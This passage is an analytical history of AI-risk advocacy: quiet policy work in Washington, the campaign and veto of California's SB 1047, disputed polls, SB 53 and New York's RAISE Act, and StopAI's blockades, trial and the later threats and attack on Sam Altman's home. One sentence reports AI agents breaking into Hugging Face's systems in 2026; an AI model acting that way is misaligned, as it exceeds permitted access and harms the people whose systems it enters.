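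These results undermine the assumption that legislators will stop listening when someone mentions extinction. They do not show that Green-Lowe was wrong about pauses, because the British statement asked only for regulation, which the governing Labour Party had already promised. A backbencher also risks much less by signing a statement than by voting against the party leadership, and legislators who accept a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. Even so, ControlAI's supporters were on record, by name, as worried about superintelligence, and journalists could report it. Quieter groups rarely had such public support, and the Center for AI Policy could not say who had accepted its edits.

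### What the quiet work won

The government institutes were the strategy's most durable success, outlasting changes of government in both countries, though under new names and with a narrower focus. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, advisers could get one within months, but the next president could cancel it with a signature. Green-Lowe thought the order would have reduced the risk only slightly even if it had survived, and that seeking it from a Democratic president had made Republican support harder to win.

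Working quietly had poor results in Congress. Two congressional bodies spent much of 2023 and 2024 writing reports on AI. Some members and many staff pressed them to take catastrophic risk seriously, but neither report proposed a binding rule to reduce it. According to Green-Lowe, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. The fellows and advisers may have prevented something worse or improved bills in ways that nobody can disclose. The strategy by its nature leaves little evidence, so neither its supporters nor its critics can prove whether it worked.

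The effect on public visibility is clearer, since policy work drew little press coverage. The Center for AI Policy, which sought out journalists, appeared in 46 news items in two years, while the Future of Life Institute had counted mentions in more than 1,300 articles in six months of 2023. Most advisers did not seek coverage, and some groups left risks out of their own documents. Segerie described a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organizations, several of which took catastrophic risk seriously in private. It named no specific risk, for fear that officials who disagreed about one would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign, but it had taken the page about risks off its own website to look more institutional, which Segerie came to regret. When groups that fear a catastrophe leave it out of their submissions, officials can reasonably conclude that few experts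 are worried.

Groups have continued to place people in government. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertised one-year posts in federal offices to work on AI security, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced fellows whose tasks include improving how the government evaluates frontier AI. Much more money now goes into open politics. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a bipartisan advocacy group tied to committees that back candidates from both parties. The $80 million is 50 times the Center for AI Policy's annual costs.

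Green-Lowe never expected Congress to pass his bill in a normal year. He wanted staffers to know the proposals and trust the people behind them by the time an accident made Congress want to act. He thought the field had wasted such an opportunity in spring 2023, when it had neither a bill nor lobbyists to promote one. The next opportunity came in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that House members from both parties called for immediate legislation that September, more than a year after the Center for AI Policy had closed.

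## The public campaign for California's SB 1047, February to September 2024

California's legislature passed binding rules on AI while advisers in Washington struggled to interest Congress in doing the same. The bill, SB 1047, was meant to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier AI, and it set off the year's largest public argument about catastrophic risk. Film stars, a former Speaker of the House and most of the leading AI companies took sides before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Its backers talked mostly about weapons and cyberattacks and rarely about extinction, but opponents still accused them of worrying about hypothetical dangers. Newsom signed a weaker law a year later.

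### What the bill would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost over $100 million. PauseAI's proposal that October set its upper limit at a tenth as many operations. Under the bill, fine-tuning (training an existing model further) created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the numbers of operations, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

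Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime
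- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write and publish a safety plan, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general could have asked a court at any time to stop a violation, but could have sought the largest fines only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation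 and 30 percent for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold.

Wiener had changed much of the bill by then. The early version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, regardless of its cost. Some changes made the bill stricter, such as the outside audits that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed. But the amendments of 15 August mostly softened it. Wiener gave up a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved some of its work to an existing agency. He also replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that developers would now have to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm,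 instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety.

### How the sponsors argued for it

In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill.

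Much of the public campaign consisted of letters from people politicians or the press might listen to. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that it required no license and that companies would assess their own risks. Some investors had dismissed those risks as science fiction. The professors answered that if this were true, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This answers objections about liability well, since a company would never pay for a disaster that cannot happen. It works less well for audits and safety plans, which cost money whether or not the danger is real.

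The legislature passed the bill by large majorities. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the final Senate vote was 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. After that, only Governor Newsom was left to persuade. He told reporters that his decision on such a bill could depend on "who the last person on the call was", which gave both sides a reason to keep lobbying him.

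On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They thought the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons, and that it was feasible for companies to test for this. Their support was awkward for OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

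ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' group, wrote to Newsom the following week. The group compared AI to social media and gun violence, where parents had been left to deal with the harm. On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians released their own letter, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). They thanked Newsom for the bills he had just signed to protect performers from digital copies of themselves, argued that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone", and reminded him that they had voted for him. The actors' union and the National Organization for Women (NOW) sent similar letters, according to NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

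Catastrophic risk remained the main argument in these letters, but in a narrower form than in 2023. Bengio and Hinton had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In their 2024 letter, they did not use the word and wrote instead about attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons and, more briefly, AI agents that act without human direction. The findings at the start of the bill also concern weapons. This narrower focus was probably sensible, since a state attorney general can sue over a cyberattack but not over human extinction. It also made the bill easier for a union or a parents' group to support.

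The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sometimes overstated their support. Their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), counts "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, a figure from a poll the sponsors had paid for.

### The disputed poll

Shortly before the Assembly vote, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, promoted a poll with a very different result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 46 percent of likely voters opposed the bill and 28 percent supported it. The Chamber did not at first release the questions, but *The American Prospect* obtained them.

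Rosenblatt had told respondents that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". He said that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave California as a result. He gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety. One question earlier, he had told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, more than half the number the state had at the time.

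The sponsors' question, by contrast, favored the bill. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal under which companies would test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before release. If a system could help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The question mentioned no costs or objections, and 77 percent of respondents were in favor. In September, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) gave voters nationwide nearly the same description and got nearly the same result.

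The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which uses polling to press politicians to act on catastrophic risk, gave respondents arguments from both sides. Its July question included the opponents' charge of "fear mongering" (AIPI, 2024). *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported the result, and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported a second result. Critics distrusted these polls too, so AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. Respondents to that poll, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, read that opponents feared the bill would concentrate power in a few companies and harm open-source AI, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons.

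| Poll (2024) | People asked | What they read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | Benefits only | 77% | not given |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Costs only | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered US voters | Benefits only | 78% | 12% |
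| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Wiener said that the Chamber's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill. The Chamber was partly right about the agency, because the Frontier Model Division was still in the text when Rosenblatt did his interviews. But Wiener removed it three days after the interviews ended, and the Chamber was still promoting the result two weeks later. The claim about small startups was misleading for any version of the bill with the $100 million threshold, since few small startups spend that much to train a single model.

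The 49-point gap between Binder's result and Rosenblatt's is far too large to be sampling error, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. Most people were probably hearing about the bill for the first time and reacting to how it was described. The question Ball helped to write is the best guide, so a clear majority of Californians would likely have supported the bill after a fair summary. But their support was soft. After the same people read more arguments from each side, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters. After they read lists of well-known people and groups on each side, that fell to 48 percent, against 33 percent for the opponents. A governor could reasonably conclude that few voters would punish him for a veto.

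### The campaign against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would burden startups, violate the US Constitution by interfering with trade between states, and help Chinese competitors. Its evidence about startups was weak. The firm wrote that early-stage companies "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training, but its examples were companies that had raised that much from investors. It also warned that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but it was counting operations used in the original training.

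Its warning about growth was better. By its own figure, the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have a successor trained with more than 10^26 in under a year. The minimum cost of $100 million would still have protected small companies as long as they spent less than that.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Anthropic, which still opposed the bill at the time, replied that a court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist attack planned on a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it. But AI developers can train a model to refuse, Anthropic argued, so they have a duty to try.

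The most serious complaint concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, a Meta executive objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a duty to meet standards that did not exist yet. Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind Firefox, joined two open-source AI groups in raising similar concerns, though it welcomed its talks with Wiener's staff. The amendments addressed only some of these concerns. A developer would not have had to shut down copies outside its control, and a small company that cheaply fine-tuned someone else's model would not have counted as its developer. But the original developer would still have been responsible for taking reasonable care over modified copies, so Meta had good reason to keep objecting.

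OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on 21 August that it supported the bill's aim but wanted Congress and federal agencies to set the rules, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Bengio and his co-signers had already argued that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it covered anyone doing business in the state, and they doubted that Congress would act. OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, as part of its evidence that the federal government was already addressing the issue.

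Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in a letter that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wanted attention to misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs, for which there was already evidence. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom for a veto on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi announced her opposition the next day. After the amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that substantial problems remained.

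The bill's supporters had mostly avoided mentioning existential risk, but Lofgren and other opponents brought it up anyway. Perhaps they knew that the Center for AI Safety had warned of extinction the year before.

Opponents also used less formal methods. Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist who was a friend of Newsom's, and the startup investor Y Combinator hired another with close ties to him. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, released an AI-generated rock song asking for a veto. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) warned him against following Europe, whose regulations, it said, had kept it from building a thriving technology sector. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren and two of her co-signers, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors, other software firms and the employees of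 all these firms. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they would probably have heard the industry's case without the donations.

### Anthropic moves halfway

Anthropic took longest to decide. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made a list of changes. It wanted the state to punish companies for actual catastrophes and otherwise only require them to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about following it. Companies would decide what was in the plan. Anthropic argued that nobody knew the best safety practices yet. Its own plan was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product.

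Wiener accepted many of the changes. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and limited the largest fines, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Anthropic had asked for 15 days) and the rules requiring cloud companies to identify large customers. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

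Fortune (2024) noted that the company declined to formally support or oppose the final version. The sponsors later summarized its position as "good on balance", which left out the company's doubt. Still, the company was a leading developer, and it had told the governor that companies like itself could afford to comply, which undercut the claim that the rules were unworkable. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill on 26 August, days after discussing it with Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety.

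Anthropic also criticized the bill's proponents for paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process", which it thought had caused much of the opposition. The perjury clause supports this view. The clause gave Andreessen Horowitz an alarming argument about criminal liability for founders, and Wiener dropped it in August with little effect on the rest of the bill.

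### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted most of the sponsors' case for acting. He disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve", thought California might have to act without Congress, and wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the bill's design. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, even outside high-risk settings. He wrote that any law should rest on evidence of what AI systems can do, and mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous month.

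Wiener replied that Newsom was saying the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that Newsom's office could have raised these points while there was still time to change the text. The complaint about smaller models is hard to reconcile with the rest of the debate, because the bill left them out in response to months of criticism that it would crush startups, and covering them would have drawn even stronger opposition. The complaint about high-risk uses reflects a real disagreement between people who worry about harms like biased hiring software and would regulate how AI is used, and people who worry that a model could help build a weapon and want to stop it before anyone can use it.

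Newsom's message is also some of the best evidence of what the campaign achieved. In 2023 the groups had made extinction a respectable topic. In September 2024, while vetoing SB 1047, the governor of the state with the most AI companies agreed in writing that catastrophic risk called for binding rules.

The campaign's reach among the general public looks much smaller. The sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 petition signatures. That is far more people than attended PauseAI's protests that year, but very few in a state of about 39 million. Rosenblatt found that 87 percent of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but he did not ask how many had heard of the bill. Nationally, YouGov's polls showed no rise in concern about AI causing human extinction between March and December.

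### Did the alarm of 2023 cause the defeat?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the AI safety movement, thinks the groups caused their own defeat. In her December 2024 review for Techdirt, she argued that they had frightened people in 2023 and then used the fear to promote strict rules that politicians came to regret. She cited the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author said it might have set the bar too high, and SB 1047, which she wrote had surprised academics and startup founders and united them against it. She also recalled that the Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which would have included Llama 2, which Meta had already released.

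That history helps explain why open-source developers distrusted a bill with a threshold a thousand times higher. The votes are also consistent with a backlash. The first Senate vote was 32 to 1, but nine senators voted against the bill in the final one, even though Wiener had softened it in between.

The three sponsors had given the opposite account on the day of the veto. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the technology industry's money and influence. Wiener said in the same statement that the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety" by forcing companies to be specific about the protections they could offer and by drawing in Hollywood, women's groups and young activists.

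Weiss-Blatt is probably right that the argument created an organized opposition, but there is little evidence that alarm was the cause. Lofgren objected to the focus on existential risk. Most of the other opponents' letters focused on liability, open source and the need for federal rules, objections they would likely have raised to any bill that exposed them to large fines. The legislature passed the bill easily, most voters favored it after hearing both sides, and Newsom made a point of saying that the risk was real. All of this would be surprising if people had simply grown tired of warnings. Anthropic's explanation, that avoidable provisions had created unnecessary opposition, fits the record at least as well, and the next bill was a test of it.

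### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and not to retaliate against employees who report dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it has no audit or shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. SB 53 is close to the honesty rules that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, without the added liability for catastrophes, and this time Anthropic endorsed the bill.

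The advocates' language changed along with the demands. In 2024 they argued that the state must keep companies from releasing something that could cause a disaster, but in 2025 they mainly argued for transparency, so that the public could see whether companies were keeping promises they had already made. SB 1047 was titled the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, while SB 53 is titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A legislator can vote for transparency without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. But SB 53 still covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

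New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its author in the state Assembly, Alex Bores, also presented it as a way to hold companies to their voluntary safety commitments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

By 2026 advocates were defending these laws against Congress. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported polls in the districts of two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, whose bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. The group said large majorities in both districts opposed weakening protections against catastrophic risk. It mentioned chatbot safety laws in the same sentence, a subject that had played almost no part in the fight over SB 1047.

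## StopAI breaks away to blockade OpenAI, from October 2024

Three weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, activists from a new group called StopAI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. They wanted the city to prosecute them so they could argue in court that AI threatened everyone's life. The first trial, in 2026, ended in a conviction. By then StopAI was probably better known for a co-founder who had disappeared after allegedly threatening to murder OpenAI employees. There is little sign that the blockades slowed OpenAI. They probably had little effect on how the public saw more moderate groups either, though later violence by other people did cause those groups trouble.

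### The split from PauseAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to use civil disobedience (openly breaking a law as a form of protest), which PauseAI forbids. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out."

Reichstadter, a jeweler with a degree in physics and math, had staged protests before. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes his two-week hunger strike over climate change in April 2022 and the 28 hours he spent on top of a Washington bridge that June to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He left two teenage children in Miami to campaign against AI in California. Kirchner, a former electrical technician in his twenties, moved from Seattle. The group had little money, and Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call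 For Doomer Rhetoric* cites a count of only four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers.

StopAI also asked for more than PauseAI did. Its interim leader said in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) that it wanted a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence. An earlier StopAI proposal, since deleted, would have banned neural networks above 10^25 operations and punished violators with life in prison. PauseAI's October 2024 proposal used the same limit, so it would stop much the same training runs today, but it would let a company exceed the limit if it could guarantee safety.

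### The plan for 21 October 2024 and the objections to it

Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, explained the plan online before the sit-in. The activists would block OpenAI's gate, let the police arrest them, and return as soon as they were released, until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, a defense that excuses a crime if the defendant committed it in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If they won, they hoped to be free to keep blocking the doors of AI companies.

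Ellen thought a handful of people could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to its recklessness, but that stopping AI would then require many other communities to act together to restrict the data, labor and hardware it depends on. He cited a poll in which 63 percent of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence, but noted that answering a poll takes very little commitment and that most people probably did not feel strongly yet. Going to jail is a much more convincing sign of strong feeling, and the sit-in was partly meant to encourage others to speak out.

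StopAI's press release put the probability of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) at more than 99 percent. The reason it gave was that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that such a system will never want something that kills us. Ellen admitted that this skipped some steps, and tried to supply them:

- Nobody can run safety experiments on a system that does not exist yet, and nobody can model everything a self-modifying machine will do to its surroundings over many years.
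- The machine's hardware needs conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures and certain chemicals.
- Components that get themselves copied more often will become more common, as in evolution. Over time the system will therefore reshape the world to suit its hardware, whatever goals its makers gave it.

This argument does not justify a figure like 99 percent. Being unable to prove that something is safe is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that disaster is nearly certain. The argument also concerns what eventually happens, over a period Ellen did not specify, whereas the necessity defense requires an emergency. Ellen rejected his colleague's suggestion that AGI might arrive within a year.

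One reader expected the 99 percent figure to make the whole appeal fail, because few experts believe it, even among those who worry about AI, and journalists and the public could easily dismiss StopAI as cranks. Climate protesters, by contrast, can point to a large body of science. Another reader replied that Extinction Rebellion had grown even though climate science gives little support to the idea of human extinction. Ellen broadly accepted the criticism of the press release.

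A reader with legal experience doubted the rest of the plan. Police often release peaceful protesters without taking them to trial. An acquittal would not generally bind other courts, and OpenAI could still have the activists removed or sue them for damages. Ellen was also skeptical about setting a precedent. He had not considered a lawsuit, but thought it might be either a serious risk or a great opportunity to present evidence against OpenAI. He predicted that the authorities would eventually have to prosecute if the activists kept coming back, and the authorities did prosecute.

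### The blockades and the subpoena

In September 2024, StopAI blocked the road outside OpenAI once and its entrance once. It held a sit-in at the entrance on 21 October, and Kirchner and Reichstadter faced charges over all three protests.

The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors, and he and others sat down in front. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cut the chain. At least six people had planned to risk arrest, and police arrested three, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The local television report opened with the group's warning of human extinction, so StopAI got its main message across.

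But the blockade took place on a Saturday. KQED, whose reporter watched the protest, noted that the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have kept many people from working on AGI that day.

StopAI continued to protest outside OpenAI every month or two in 2025. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and call for an end to the technology's development. He ended the strike after 30 days without a reply because his body "was beginning to shut down".

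StopAI got much more attention on 3 November 2025, when a member of the activists' legal defense team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. StopAI wanted a jury to hear Altman questioned about the risk of extinction. The stunt was legal, and it made national headlines, which the chained doors had not done. Altman never had to testify because a judge threw out the subpoena in December.

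### The trial and the necessity defense

After several delays, the trial opened in 2026 with one defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had spent 40 years at City College of San Francisco and had joined the February blockade. Techdirt dates two earlier StopAI trials to January and October 2025, but Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) calls Kaufmyn the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, and KQED was still reporting postponements in December 2025. About 20 StopAI members came to a press conference on the City Hall steps, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn said the court had given the group only a few days' notice.

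Her lawyer planned to argue necessity. Kaufmyn had told reporters in November that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", which at least answered the objection that the danger was too remote. The defense was still unlikely to succeed, because California law also requires that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, and people were lawfully campaigning against the same companies all over the world. On 30 April 2026 a state appeals court had rejected a similar argument from Wayne Hsiung, an animal activist who had taken birds from egg and duck farms. California Farm Bureau's *The People V. Wayne Hsiung* (2026) reports that the court overturned two of his three convictions on other grounds, because the jury should have been allowed to consider whether he believed his actions were legal.

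In June a jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The verdict ended the hope that a necessity defense would make blocking OpenAI legal. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. It is less clear whether the judge formally let them consider necessity. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) does not mention the defense, and quotes the prosecutor Brooke Jenkins as saying the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

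The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve about seven. Her term began on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), which says she was probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. A human rights group condemned the sentence in Khan's *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (2026), and some supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk".

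Kaufmyn reached an audience from jail that she had not reached through her trial. Speaking from her cell to the national news program Democracy Now!, she first warned that AI systems might take control and kill everyone, then talked about Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. The program's written summary, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026), quotes her only on the harms that AI is already causing. When a protester lists many complaints, editors can choose among them, and here they left out her warning about AI taking control, which was the reason StopAI had chained the doors.

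Police arrested Kaufmyn's co-defendant Reichstadter again in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI. The jail initially held him without bond, but he was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened. Kirchner, another co-defendant, was missing, with a warrant out for his arrest.

### The threat of November 2025 and the attack of April 2026

Kirchner had disappeared on 21 November 2025. StopAI said that earlier that week he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Members met him later the same day, and he accepted responsibility. They expelled him, told the police, and warned the major AI companies because they feared he might get a weapon. On the morning of the 21st they found his home unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop left behind.

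He was due in court that day and did not appear. Callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees to take off their badges when they left. The company's security team saw no sign of an active threat, and StopAI knew of no specific threat. There is no report that Kirchner attacked anybody after the assault inside StopAI. At her 2026 press conference, Kaufmyn asked him to get in touch. Nobody in the group had seen him since he vanished.

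On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. He had written a manifesto warning of humanity's "extinction", according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Police arrested two more people that Sunday after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether the shooting was connected to him.

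Moreno-Gama belonged to neither PauseAI nor StopAI, although he had used both groups' public forums. He posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server over two years, including one in December 2025 that read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. On StopAI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when someone told him it would.

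Both groups condemned the attack, and StopAI said it had removed both of its founders in 2025. But Reichstadter still spoke at the press conference for Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group, so the separation seems to have been incomplete.

### Does talk of extinction radicalize people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had blamed the alarm of 2023 for a political backlash, made a more serious charge in Techdirt after Kirchner disappeared. She argued that if people believe extinction is close, almost anything they do to prevent it looks like a small sacrifice, so young and anxious followers may turn to violence even if nobody tells them to. After the attack on Altman's home, she extended the argument to prominent figures such as Yudkowsky, and to Elmore. She accused Elmore of "raising the stakes about doom" but accepted that Elmore never advocated violence.

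Her evidence about StopAI's founders is strong. In October 2024 Kirchner said on a podcast that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon", which is the reasoning she describes. A month earlier, Reichstadter had written that if AI developers were treated in proportion to the danger they posed, "many would have a bullet put through their head". StopAI accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder" of every living thing. The group called itself nonviolent throughout, and its blockades were nonviolent, but its founders spoke as if they were defending themselves against killers.

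The argument is weaker when applied to everyone who warns of extinction. By 2026 tens of thousands of people had signed statements about the danger, and millions had heard Yudkowsky and Soares explain it. Two alleged cases are far too few to show how often such warnings lead to violence, or whether the same people would have found another cause. Telling people that a technology may kill them is also different from telling them that particular employees are murdering their families, though Weiss-Blatt tends to treat both as a single kind of rhetoric. Campaigners who believe the danger is real can't be expected to keep quiet about it, but they would lose very little by not accusing particular employees of murder.

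Elmore replied that PauseAI had always prohibited violence, vetted its volunteers and tightly controlled its messages. She called attempts to link PauseAI to the attack a smear. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, thought the attack made peaceful organizing more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, and StopAI did report its co-founder, Kirchner, to the police. But he had renounced nonviolence despite spending more than a year in peaceful organizing.

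Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse extremists, who want to destroy technology by force, with campaigners who want regulation or a pause. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and argued that ignoring their concerns can make violence more likely. He gave the example of the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machines. StopAI doesn't fit well into either of his categories, since it wanted a permanent ban and broke the law, but used no force against people.

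### Did StopAI help or hurt more moderate groups?

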